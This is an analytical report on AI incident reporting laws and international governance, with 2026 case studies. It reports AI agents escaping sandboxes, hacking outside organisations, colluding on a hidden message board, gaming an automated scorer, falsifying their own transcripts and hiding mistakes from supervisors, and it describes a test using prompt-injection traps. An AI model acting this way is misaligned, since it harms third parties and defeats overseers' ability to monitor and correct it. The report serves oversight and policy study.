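In *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) examined public information on 24 countries up to the end of August 2026 and found that fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The sample was not meant to represent all countries, but it suggests that a developer operating internationally will often find no government office to receive its incident reports.

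A developer decides for itself whether an event meets the legal definition of a reportable incident, and the regulator may never learn about a wrong decision. The audit duty in Illinois's Senate Bill 315 could help, because an auditor who could read the incident logs might find events that the developer should have reported. The audit would be much less useful if the developer could withhold those logs.

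Australia plans broader duties. On 10 November 2026, after OpenAI agents had infiltrated a government health website, ministers announced that they would legislate for all "frontier AI" companies operating in the country. According to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), companies would have to keep security controls throughout development and deployment, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation, and quickly notify the government of incidents. They would also have to publish safety frameworks and respond when standards change.

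A new regulator would enforce the rules, with technical help from the Australian AI Safety Institute. This would combine a testing institute's expertise with the power to impose sanctions, which such institutes normally lack. Developers could also become more guarded with the institute, because its staff would advise a regulator that can punish them. The legislation will need to state which of the institute's findings go to the regulator.

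Australia's plan is not yet law, and the announcement included no draft legislation. The government has not defined a frontier company, a notifiable incident or "rapidly", and it has promised "significant penalties" without giving an amount. Separately, a review of the health website case recommended considering making it compulsory to report misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents caused by agents. The government accepted the review's recommendations, so Australia may require reports of events that California and New York leave out.

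### Definitions that are too narrow or too broad

The escaped agent shows that the states' definitions are too narrow for learning from control incidents. Officials would hear of the escape if it had injured someone, but not if the same fault had done no physical harm and was still easy to fix. The high threshold keeps officials from receiving too many trivial reports, which was a reasonable concern for two of the first laws of this kind. But whether a report is due then depends partly on luck, since the same agent could have entered a hospital's server.

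Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, object to using computing power to decide which models the law covers. They argue that regulators should look at an agent's autonomy, its tools and where it operates. They cite University of Toronto researchers who showed that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. The developer of a smaller model like these might fall outside both state laws, however dangerous an agent built on it became.

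This is a good argument for changing the threshold but a weak one against a legal duty. A developer can measure computing power before training starts, while autonomy is harder to measure and depends on how customers use the model. The EU bases its definition of systemic risk on capability and likely impact. California's Department of Technology must review the state's definitions every year from 2027, but only the legislature can change them. New York's office can recommend changes and write some additional reporting rules itself.

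The Frontier Model Forum warns that a broad definition could make serious cases hard to find among trivial ones. To limit this, the law could require a brief notice whenever an agent enters an outsider's system without permission, and a full report only when there was serious harm or a clear risk of it. The Code already has a lighter method for near misses. A developer reporting a serious incident must include any related pattern in its monitoring data, and can give a total instead of reporting each near miss separately. However, this requirement applies only after something serious has happened.

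### Deadlines shorter than an investigation

The laws require less information at the start, which largely avoids the risk, raised by the Frontier Model Forum, that short deadlines could push developers into guessing at causes. California's and New York's forms cover the date of the event, why it qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use. A developer can file an amended report when it learns more.

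The EU Code requires more in the first report, including the chain of events, the harm, the victims and the developer's response. But the developer only has to give what it knows, and it can note what is still missing and submit the root cause analysis later. It must send an update at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

A short deadline can still make a report less candid, especially if officials could use an early mistake as evidence. New York's office must consider passing reports to the attorney general, who can sue the company. In the EU, act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes the Commission's assurance that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but says this may not hold in practice. The AI Office can at least formally demand more information when a report is thin. The state laws do not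 expressly give their reporting offices a similar power to question a particular developer, although New York's office could add reporting requirements by rule.

The deadlines also don't help if a developer is slow to notice an incident, as Anthropic was with the false tip to the Philadelphia police. California's 15 days begin only when the developer discovers the incident, and the Code's deadlines begin when the developer learns that its model was involved. Regulators therefore need to examine how developers look for incidents as well as how fast they report them.

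### Reports that reach no other developer

Even a timely incident report can leave every other developer with the same flaw. GovAI points out that the EU does not require developers to share what they learn across the industry, or require an independent investigation. The state laws let officials send reports to other parts of government but set up no channel to other companies. Their yearly summaries are useful for counting incidents but come far too late to help fix an open security hole.

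Confidentiality explains only part of the gap. The exemptions from public records law stop journalists and competitors from demanding a report, and California's legislature justified them on the grounds that publication could threaten public safety or disrupt the response to an incident. But a regulator could remove the company's name and the working details of an attack, then warn other developers about the underlying fault. New York's office can consider new rules on sharing plans and information after an incident, so it may be able to arrange such warnings without another statute.

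A private forum can still share technical details faster because its members need no official approval, so it is a useful addition to a legal duty.

### Agencies without enough staff

Judging whether a developer has correctly explained an agent's behaviour takes a great deal of expertise. California's reports go to an agency known mainly for responding to disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes, and New York's go to a department that supervises banks and insurers. If neither hires people who understand frontier models, developers will do the work of reporting but officials won't be able to assess what they receive.

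New York partly addresses this by requiring large developers to pay shares of the new office's operating costs. They cannot lawfully develop or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement and payment. Unlike a company that funds an industry forum, they cannot withdraw the money if they dislike the office's questions. The levy still does not guarantee that the office can match developers' salaries, and SB 53 includes no similar source of money.

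The EU can bring in independent experts for evaluations and consult its scientific panel, which includes the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. These experts could help with a few important cases, but they cannot replace permanent staff who read every report and notice when two companies describe the same fault. The states' narrow definitions should keep the number of reports low at first. If lawmakers broaden them to include cases like the escaped agent, they will need to pay for more staff to read the reports.

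## The case for international bodies

Suppose the escaped agent's developer is in San Francisco, and the agent entered a server belonging to a software company in Nairobi whose customers include hospitals in Kenya and India. California would not require a report, because nobody was hurt. CISA exists to protect American infrastructure, and the EU's AI Office might have no right to be told about an event that did not affect the European market. The software company would probably depend on the developer to tell it, and the hospitals would depend on the software company.

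A national desk works mainly for the country that pays for it. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh's survey suggests that many other countries have no office that could receive a warning.

Foreign developers are left out too. The Frontier Model Forum's six members are all American, so a warning about a new jailbreak may never reach Mistral in France, Cohere in Canada or Sakana AI in Japan, whose models could have the same weakness. And if one fault causes a break-in in each of three countries, three national offices may each record an isolated incident where a shared office would recognise a pattern. The governments and companies that signed the Paris call for AI safety and security in November 2026 accepted the premise of this argument, writing that frontier models "transcend national borders in their development, deployment and impact", as quoted by BetaKit.

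### The network of testing institutes

One international network lets governments share knowledge about testing. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), and the United Kingdom took over as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

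In July 2026 the members met in Seoul and completed their first joint guidance, which UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes. The guidance advises outside evaluators on choosing what to measure, making results comparable, drawing out a model's best performance and keeping proper logs. A government cannot make much use of another government's test result without knowing how the testers obtained it.

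The network's third joint exercise, its largest when the members published the results, shows how hard that is. Institutes from eight countries and the European Commission took part, though the United States is not on the list of participants. One part of the exercise, led by Singapore, examined whether AI agents would commit fraud or leak sensitive information. As Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, explain, the testers gave two models three kinds of task:

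- **A harmful request**, such as finding a fake passport. The agent passed if it refused outright.
- **A harmless request with a trap**, such as reading a file that contained hidden instructions to send the user's money to a stranger. The agent passed if it did the work and ignored the trap.
- **A harmless request that an agent could easily handle badly**, such as posting a set of messages, one of which included a password. The agent passed if it left the password out or asked what to do.

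The testers took most of the tasks from public benchmarks, and Kenya wrote ten new ones on fraud. The institutes translated the tasks from English into eight languages, for a total of about 1,500. The agents' tools were simulated, so no real money or data moved. Two other models judged each agent's reasoning and actions, and people who knew the language checked the verdicts.

The agents did badly. According to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, the better model passed at most about 57% of the tasks in any language, and the other at most about 35%. The best pass rates in an earlier exercise based on conversation were about 99%, though UK AISI warns that the two exercises used different models and topics. The pass rate also reflects competence as well as safety. An agent failed if it refused a harmless request or could not work its tools, so the figures do not mean that the better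 agent did something harmful in 43% of cases.

The model judges were also unreliable. One disagreed with the human reviewers in about 23% of cases and the other in about 28%, and in most languages both were more lenient than the reviewers. This is a problem for any plan to monitor agents cheaply around the world, because model judges would have to do much of the work.

In the second part of the exercise, testers from Britain, Australia and the EU AI Office ran two open models on hacking problems and varied the settings. One model became less accurate as the testers raised its temperature, which controls how random its answers are, while the other's accuracy hardly changed. Faults in the test computers appeared in 13% to 40% of the tasks the models failed, so the scores may have understated their ability. Two institutes could therefore test the same model honestly and reach different conclusions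 about how dangerous it is.

The institutes published all this without naming the models. That suited an exercise about methods, but a hospital choosing an agent cannot tell from the results which one to avoid. The members also have not agreed on how much evaluators should disclose. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists this among the unresolved questions from their December meeting. Canada's institute has since argued for as much openness as possible, except for material such as test questions about weapons and details of jailbreaks.

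National interests also influence the network. NIST (2026) wrote in February that CAISI would use it to "advocate for U.S. interests" as well as for sound measurement. The larger problem for the company in Nairobi is that Kenya's membership would not help it. The network's published work covers how to test models and includes no channel for telling a member that someone's agent has entered a server on its territory.

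### The OECD's definitions and the companies' reports

An international warning system needs countries to define "incident" the same way. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy states, defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm, including harm to people's health, their rights, property or critical infrastructure. If the event could plausibly have led to such harm but did not, the OECD calls it a hazard.

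The escaped agent would fit one of the two categories, depending on whether the break-in damaged the company or violated its rights. Either way, an office using these terms could record it, even though California and New York would not require a report. The OECD has also drawn up a common reporting framework, a standard list of facts to record about each event, so that officials in different countries can compare their records. Neither document requires developers to report anything.

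Developers send the OECD some information about themselves through the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 group of large democracies began in 2023. Companies can answer a questionnaire on how they identify and manage risks, and the OECD publishes the answers. G7 ministers reaffirmed their support for this framework in 2026, according to CADE's *G7 ministers back AI openness, synthetic content detection, and child online safety*. The answers show foreign governments what procedures a company says it has. But companies describe themselves only periodically, so the answers cannot serve as warnings of an attack, and a company that handles incidents badly can still describe a good procedure.

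### The Paris call

The Paris call comes closer to what the company in Nairobi needs, because its signatories promised to warn one another. French President Emmanuel Macron brought together about 50 political leaders, company executives and researchers on 9 November 2026, mostly by video. Not everyone who took part signed. The table follows the lists in NTV's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketlerinden yapay zeka adımı. Güvenlik bildirimi imzalandı* (2026) and dpa-AFX's *ROUNDUP/KI-Risiken*, and BetaKit's account of who stayed away.

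| | Signed | Did not sign |
|---|---|---|
| Governments | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands, Norway | Britain, Japan, Sierra Leone and the United States, which all took part in the meeting; China |
| Companies | Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI, Synthesia | Google and Meta, among others |
| Civil society | AI Safety Connect, Ifri, LawZero, SaferAI | |

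Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* also names Japan as an early supporter, but Japan is not on the list that the Canadian prime minister's office published.

The signatories agreed to build a common testing framework on the work of NAAIMES. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), evaluators would focus on hacking, on nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons, and on loss of control. The signatories would publish non-sensitive results in a standard format and collect them in a public repository. If its entries name the models, the repository would improve on the anonymous results of the joint exercise. The developers also promised to let qualified independent experts evaluate their systems and to build in ways to shut the systems down.

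The signatories promised to strengthen early warning and notification of serious events, including cyber incidents and possible losses of control. They will also study whether to create a dedicated mechanism for international cooperation. Governments plan to set up secure channels for whistleblowers and have promised to clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage that crosses borders. Clarifying responsibility could matter a great deal to foreign victims, who may now struggle to determine which country's courts would hear their claims.

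Much of this is still an intention. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) points out that the French presidency's announcement gave no timetable and no sanctions. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against the text but that it would never work without regulators to follow it up. His objection is strong for a developer that wants to hide something, but weaker for one that would warn a foreign victim if it knew whom to call. A list of contacts and a standard form would help the second developer even if nobody could punish it.

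The missing signatures also limit the call. Only three of the Frontier Model Forum's six members signed. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, offered UK AISI's expertise but did not sign. He intends to put AI high on the agenda when Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. China belongs to the G20, so the group could reach a government that the Paris call has not. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported more exchange on risk assessment but stressed that states may supervise models in different ways.

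### The channel between Washington and Beijing

China is not a member of NAAIMES, and neither the Chinese government nor any Chinese company is among the signatories in Paris. Chinese developers can be legally required to report to the EU's AI Office if they sell a sufficiently capable model in Europe, but reporting to a regulator does not give them access to what other developers have learned.

China has also helped to found an international organisation. On 16 July 2026, officials from 29 countries, including Russia, Iran, Brazil and Indonesia, signed an agreement to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai. Tehran Times' *Iran becomes a founding member of WAICO* describes WAICO's main concerns as narrowing the gap between rich and poor countries in access to technology and helping developing countries to shape rules and standards. WAICO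 might one day exchange safety information too, but if it does so separately from NAAIMES, one group may not learn of a flaw that the other discovers.

Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on the most direct link at their summit in September 2026. The White House announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that, in the American account, the leaders agreed to use the term "super intelligence" and the talks are called the US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue. China's statement the next day called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026).

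The two sides used different names and also described the substance differently. Trump wrote before the summit that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China took the same position. Xi spoke of a responsibility to keep AI under human control. Neither remark specifies which events either government would report. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that the White House did not say when the channel would start, which incidents would justify using it, or what each side would disclose.

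Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected different events to trigger its use. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger was an agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, expected the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. If the escaped agent had entered a server in Shanghai and harmed nobody, Washington would warn Beijing under Triolo's version but not under Chan's.

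Triolo also pointed out that each government would first need a domestic system requiring its major developers to report serious incidents, because it can't share information it doesn't have. The United States has no such federal requirement. An American warning to China would therefore start with a developer's voluntary report, and a developer might hesitate to report an incident if it expected the details to reach Beijing.

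In November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the US and China had established the dialogue and were setting up the channel. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quotes him as expecting the two sides to share best practices for testing advanced models before release. That would go further than the experts had predicted, and it would link China's testers to American ones, which NAAIMES does not do. On 12 November, EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) still described the channel as under development.

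### A body with powers of its own

In a joint statement during the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026, twenty governments asked UN members to consider founding a body that could set standards, make it possible to verify compliance, and call governments together when models reach certain levels of capability. They included Canada, Finland, Germany, Ireland, Norway, South Africa and Turkey, according to *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (Karadeglija, 2026). A few days earlier, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, had called for a global "technology stability" body, according to *As the debate over AI's safety rages on around the world* (CityNews, 2026).

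Each of the three functions would fill a gap in the existing arrangements. Standards could set a single definition of a reportable incident and a single reporting deadline, so that developers would not need a lawyer in every country to tell whether an event counts. Verification would mean checking that a company or state had done what it promised. In the case of the escaped agent, inspectors might compare the developer's report with its logs, as the EU's AI Office can already demand to do for models covered by EU law. The third function would bring governments together when a model became able to do something dangerous, without waiting for an accident.

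Calling a meeting when a model crosses a threshold depends on measuring the model accurately, and the network's joint exercise suggests that tests are not yet reliable enough for this. If a change of settings or a faulty test computer can alter a score, a state could always dispute whether a model had crossed the threshold. The institution would have to set the test procedure in advance, or let several institutes repeat the test before it called a meeting.

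#### Who would let the inspectors in

An international body gets its powers from the states that join it. On the day the twenty governments issued their statement, Trump told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI. Most of the leading developers are American, so inspectors from a body the United States had refused to join would have no right to enter their laboratories. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks the modest results of the September summit may already be close to the most that US-China relations allow.

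The members could still use their own laws to require every developer that sells a frontier model in their markets to send incident reports to the common body, much as the EU requires reports to the AI Office. If twenty countries did this together, a company might accept the shared duty more readily than twenty separate ones. The requirement would not give the body the right to inspect a laboratory in California, and it would work only as long as developers valued access to those markets more than keeping incidents private. But it would not need American or Chinese consent, and the body could begin by receiving reports and acquire the right to inspect later.

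#### What states would hold back

Governments have good reasons to keep some of this information from one another. Suppose the escaped agent had got in through an unknown flaw in widely used login software. From a full report to an international body, every member's intelligence service would learn how to exploit the flaw before anyone had fixed it. Triolo thought whether the US-China channel lasts would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information, and protecting it would be harder for a body with dozens of members than for two governments.

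Splitting the report would reduce the danger. The first notice could name the affected organisation, the time of the break-in and the model involved, which is enough for the victim to disconnect the server and start to investigate. The method of attack could go only to the software's maker until a fix was available, and then to everyone. Canada's institute proposed a similar split for test results, withholding jailbreaks and weapons data but publishing the rest. No reporting format would prevent a state from keeping quiet if it wanted to exploit the flaw itself.

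#### Whether it could act in time

An AI agent can do a lot of damage while several governments agree on the wording of an alert. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, told VOA that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure should quickly reach the leaders of both countries. A body that had to consult its members first would only delay the news.

The developer should therefore warn the company in Nairobi directly and send the international body a copy. The body would not need to approve the warning or manage the response. If it kept a current list of emergency contacts in each country, the developer could find the right person within minutes. If the company did not answer, a Kenyan official could telephone it. Afterwards, the body would do the slower work of comparing the case with others and telling developers elsewhere what to repair. A delay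 of a few days at this stage would do much less harm than a delay in the first warning, although an attacker who had learned of the flaw could still exploit it during that time.

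## Where the incidents of 2026 were reported

The escaped agent in the earlier examples is imaginary, but developers disclosed several similar events in 2026. In the six cases below, a model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google affected an outside organisation in a way its developer had not intended.

Delays in the table run from the event to the first known notice to the affected organisation, or to public disclosure if the date of that notice is unknown. Only the month is public for several events, so some delays are ranges or minimums. The last column covers AI-specific reporting laws and leaves out others, such as data breach laws. "Apparently not" is a judgement based on the legal definitions.

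| Case | Event | Developer noticed | Who found it first | Who learned of it, in order | Delay in days | Did an AI law require a report? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Alert on 19 July; link to Hugging Face on 20 July | Hugging Face | From Hugging Face: law enforcement and the public by 16 July. From OpenAI: Hugging Face on 20 July, the European Commission at an unknown time before the announcement, the public on 21 July | 9 | California: no, officials said. EU: disputed |
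| Anthropic's models and three organisations | From April | Unknown | Unknown | European Commission, then the public on 30 July; date the organisations learned of it unknown | 91–120, from the earliest event to the public | California: no. EU: disputed |
| OpenAI's agent and the Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | Unknown | Unknown | Australian government on 10 September, the public on 23 September | 84 | Apparently not; Australia had no such law |
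| Google's model and three companies | May | Unknown | Unknown | The public in September, through a press report that Google then confirmed; date the companies learned of it unknown | 93–152, to the confirmation | California: apparently not. EU: unclear |
| Anthropic's model and the State Department's visa form | May to August | Unknown | Apparently Anthropic | US government on an unknown date, the public in October | At least 123 from the first application and 31 from the last, to the public | Apparently not |
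| Anthropic's model and the Philadelphia police | July | Late September | Anthropic | Police in early October, the public in October | At least 62 | Apparently not |

### How OpenAI and Hugging Face connected the attack

OpenAI's agents broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, while being tested on their hacking ability. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face caught and contained the attack, reported it to law enforcement and disclosed it publicly on 16 July. It knew that an autonomous AI agent was responsible, but didn't know whose agent it was.

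Hugging Face wanted to use leading AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, but the models' safety filters blocked the attack commands in the records. After two of Anthropic's models refused, Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. OpenAI later gave Hugging Face access to its models with fewer restrictions. A victim may therefore need a developer's help before anyone knows which developer caused the incident.

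On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had affected its data. According to the technical report OpenAI published in August, a monitoring tool raised an alert on 19 July about unusual activity inside OpenAI, and staff traced the activity to a hacking test. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with another company, and told Hugging Face.

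Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack. In its own investigation, it had found the same storage account and the address of an OpenAI server. By comparing these details, the companies worked out that they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI announced its role on 21 July.

According to OpenAI, the connection came from direct contact between Hugging Face and OpenAI, without a regulator or industry forum involved. Luck also played a part, because OpenAI had known about the attack on Hugging Face since at least 17 July but made the connection only after a separate alert about its own systems.

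#### Warnings that stayed inside OpenAI

OpenAI had seen signs of trouble weeks earlier. In late May, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet when they were not allowed to. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to agents in a hacking test, but on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of Artifactory, a system that supplied them with software packages. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

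OpenAI did promptly tell one outside company, JFrog, which makes Artifactory, about the flaw that the agents had exploited. It reported the flaw on 6 July, and hacking tests resumed the next day. In making the report, OpenAI followed a well-established practice among software companies of telling one another about flaws. But its incident response leaders did not yet understand that the agents were using the system to cooperate, so they could not have warned anyone about that.

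These signals also make it harder to say when OpenAI discovered the problem. The table uses 19 July because the alert that day led to the discovery of the Hugging Face attack. A regulator investigating the agents' earlier escapes could reasonably count from May.

#### What the authorities heard

OpenAI told the European Commission before it told the public, according to the official Reuters quoted. The company had linked its agents to the attack only the day before its announcement, so the Commission probably heard within about a day of the discovery.

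The AI Act's exemption for testing may mean that OpenAI did not have to tell the Commission. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, thinks the exemption probably covers the event. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* raises a similar doubt about the unreleased model that carried out most of the attack. The argument is weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part, because OpenAI had released it on 9 July, two days before the attack.

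OpenAI filed an incident report about a separate case, the hijacking of a German website. A Commission spokesman, quoted in The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, said such reports must be precise about the measures a company intends to take.

In California, an official from the Governor's Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the Hugging Face breach "did not meet the threshold" for a mandatory report, according to Mission Local. In July, Arnold and Llerena (2026) had been less certain in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, where they thought the breach might count as deception by a model but doubted it showed the materially higher catastrophic risk the law also requires. They also noted that nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide their actions.

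Sixteen days after the hearing, outside investigators reported that agents had falsified small parts of their own records. This strengthens the case that the agents used deception, although they were targeting an automated scorer. The state would still have to find the higher risk. California officials had given their view before this evidence was public.

The state's attorney general has announced an investigation of his own. Members of Congress have demanded records from OpenAI, but Mission Local reported in September that they had had little success. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that OpenAI said it had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities about the breach.

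### The investigation by METR and Redwood

OpenAI invited three outside researchers to study how the agents had behaved: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation. They describe the work in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's technical report.

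The researchers planned to spend two days at OpenAI, but the company invited them back twice and they stayed six days in total. They took no payment, although OpenAI let them use GPT-5.6 Sol for free to analyse the data. They estimate that this use cost about $400,000.

OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work, including the agents' unedited reasoning, and 1.2 million entries from the message board the agents had built. They also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers. But they could not run the main model involved or search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they had to ask for any further data.

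On the first two visits, the researchers had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the third, OpenAI ran a simple search for agents that had used the message board, which produced almost 1,200 transcripts. The researchers substantially expanded and revised their findings after each return visit. An investigation limited to the original two days would have given a much poorer account of the incident.

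#### What the researchers found

OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. Roughly 1,200 of them found the message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 then attacked Hugging Face. The agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help the group and were generally inclined to help one another.

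Many of the agents had tasks that they could not complete as the test required. The test's creators estimate that this is true of about 30% to 40% of its target programs. The agents therefore looked for ways to fool the automated scorer, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

OpenAI's report instead emphasizes that the agents cheated by looking for the solutions. The difference affects how a developer should respond, because keeping solutions off the internet would not stop agents from manipulating the scorer, whereas removing impossible tasks could reduce the pressure to cheat in either way. The outside researchers therefore added to OpenAI's account as well as confirming it.

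At least 20% of the agents showed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. About 7% of the transcripts contained false records of commands, although the researchers found only small, easy-to-spot tests. Future investigators can't assume that an agent's transcript accurately records what it did.

#### What the investigation left out

The agreed period ran from 26 June to 13 July, so it excluded the warning signs in May and OpenAI's response after 19 July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives a shorter period of 7 to 13 July, which was the researchers' main focus. They also agreed not to examine several important subjects:

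- whether the incident was part of a broader pattern
- how training had produced the behaviour
- how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked and how far the agents had compromised other systems
- how well OpenAI had investigated the incident and planned to prevent another

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the policy group Encode AI, told Mission Local that there was an "open question of what OpenAI knew and when the company knew it". OpenAI's own report describes the missed signals, which partly answers that question. But the researchers had not seen the report before publication, and checking it was not part of their job.

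OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from what the researchers published. In return, the researchers could describe the terms of their work and say whether OpenAI had removed anything important without an explanation that both sides accepted. They said it had not. In one place they noted that OpenAI had removed some context about how the main model was trained and used, so readers can see where this information is missing.

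Because there was so much data, Wijk and colleagues could not read most of it. They had GPT-5.6 Sol analyse it and checked samples by hand. GPT-5.6 Sol made errors that they did not catch for some time. It was also one of the two models that had attacked Hugging Face, and they say they cannot rule out that it misled them. They are less confident in their findings than they would be for a simpler incident.

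METR has since called for independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst cases. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants these researchers to be able to run the models involved and analyse training data. At OpenAI, the researchers could not run the main model, and its training was outside their remit.

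### Anthropic's and Google's disclosures

Nine days after OpenAI announced its role in the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three organisations during cybersecurity tests. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) dates the tests to April. In PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*, the company explains that it tests models before release because it does not yet know what they can do. That uncertainty is a good reason to run the tests, but it also means that a developer should be ready to warn outsiders when one goes wrong.

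One of Google's models reached three companies in May, which Google confirmed after a press report in September. Fladgate lists Google among four developers that confirmed containment failures that month. The case shows that the public may not learn of an incident that a developer knows about until a journalist reports it. Google may have warned the companies privately much earlier, so its late confirmation does not show how long they waited to be told.

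In October, Anthropic disclosed the visa applications and the false tip sent to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic itself reported the applications to the government. Officials had not processed any of them, and the State Department said its systems were never compromised, according to Hoefer.

In Philadelphia, the false tip concerned a homicide, and the police criticised a delay of roughly two months in detecting and reporting it.

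### Australia's Rapid Review

On 18 June, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public on 23 September, 97 days after the incident and 13 days after the government learned of it.

OpenAI announced its role in the Hugging Face attack more than seven weeks before it told Australia about the case there. After the attack, it searched millions of past model runs for similar behaviour, and it may have found the Australian case only during that search. Outsiders don't know when OpenAI found the case, so they cannot tell whether it was slow to detect the access or slow to report it.

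The government ordered a Rapid Review by several agencies, led by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet. Piper Alderman reports that the government released the review's 18 recommendations on 10 November, accepted them all and said work on them had begun. It called the incident unacceptable and OpenAI's disclosure inadequate.

Besides mandatory reporting, the review recommended exploring protections for people who report incidents, near misses and vulnerabilities, and considering changes to criminal law for serious misconduct. The government plans a wider law on frontier AI but has not yet said whether it will include the protections.

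Unlike METR and Redwood, the Australian agencies did not need OpenAI's agreement to examine how it had handled disclosure. But the government owned the portal, so its agencies may have been less willing to criticise the portal's security than OpenAI's conduct. An investigator independent of both OpenAI and the government would be better placed to examine the whole incident.

### OpenAI's framework for reporting misalignment

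On 16 September, OpenAI published a framework for reporting misalignment, which is AI behaviour that departs from what people intend. *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'* (Wheatley, 2026) describes it as a way for users to report such behaviour. OpenAI also disclosed six further incidents from the previous six months, all involving systems still in development. Its agents had invented data, moved files onto the public internet without permission and hidden mistakes from the people supervising them.

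OpenAI said decisions about how AI should advance must rest on evidence that people outside the leading developers can examine. According to PYMNTS, OpenAI has also said that the industry has no established standard for disclosing misaligned behaviour in training, testing or use. PYMNTS also reports that the company says it is working with dozens of regulators worldwide.

Publishing such incidents gives outsiders information that current laws often do not require developers to disclose. If a developer reports that its model hides mistakes, others can check whether their own models do the same, even if the behavior does no immediate harm. But OpenAI controls the framework and chooses which of its own incidents to publish.

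OpenAI told the Australian government about the access in the Medicare case six days before it published the framework. The public learned of it from Albanese a week after publication. OpenAI may have had a good reason to wait, such as giving officials time to investigate. Even so, someone who read the six new reports in September would not have learned about this more serious incident, which OpenAI had already confirmed to the government.

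In its August technical report, OpenAI also promised to change its internal procedures. It said it would set severity levels at which staff must escalate misaligned behaviour, and make clear who decides whether to pause a test or coordinate notices to affected parties. This could have helped in May and June, when staff did not stop the tests despite the warning signs. But OpenAI committed to notifying affected parties only "where appropriate" and set no deadline.

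### The pattern, and the cases nobody has disclosed

The affected organisation or the public usually learned of an incident months after it happened. The shortest known delay by far was the nine days Hugging Face waited for OpenAI to identify itself, and Hugging Face had already discovered the attack by then. In the other five cases, at least two months passed between the first event and the first notice with a known date.

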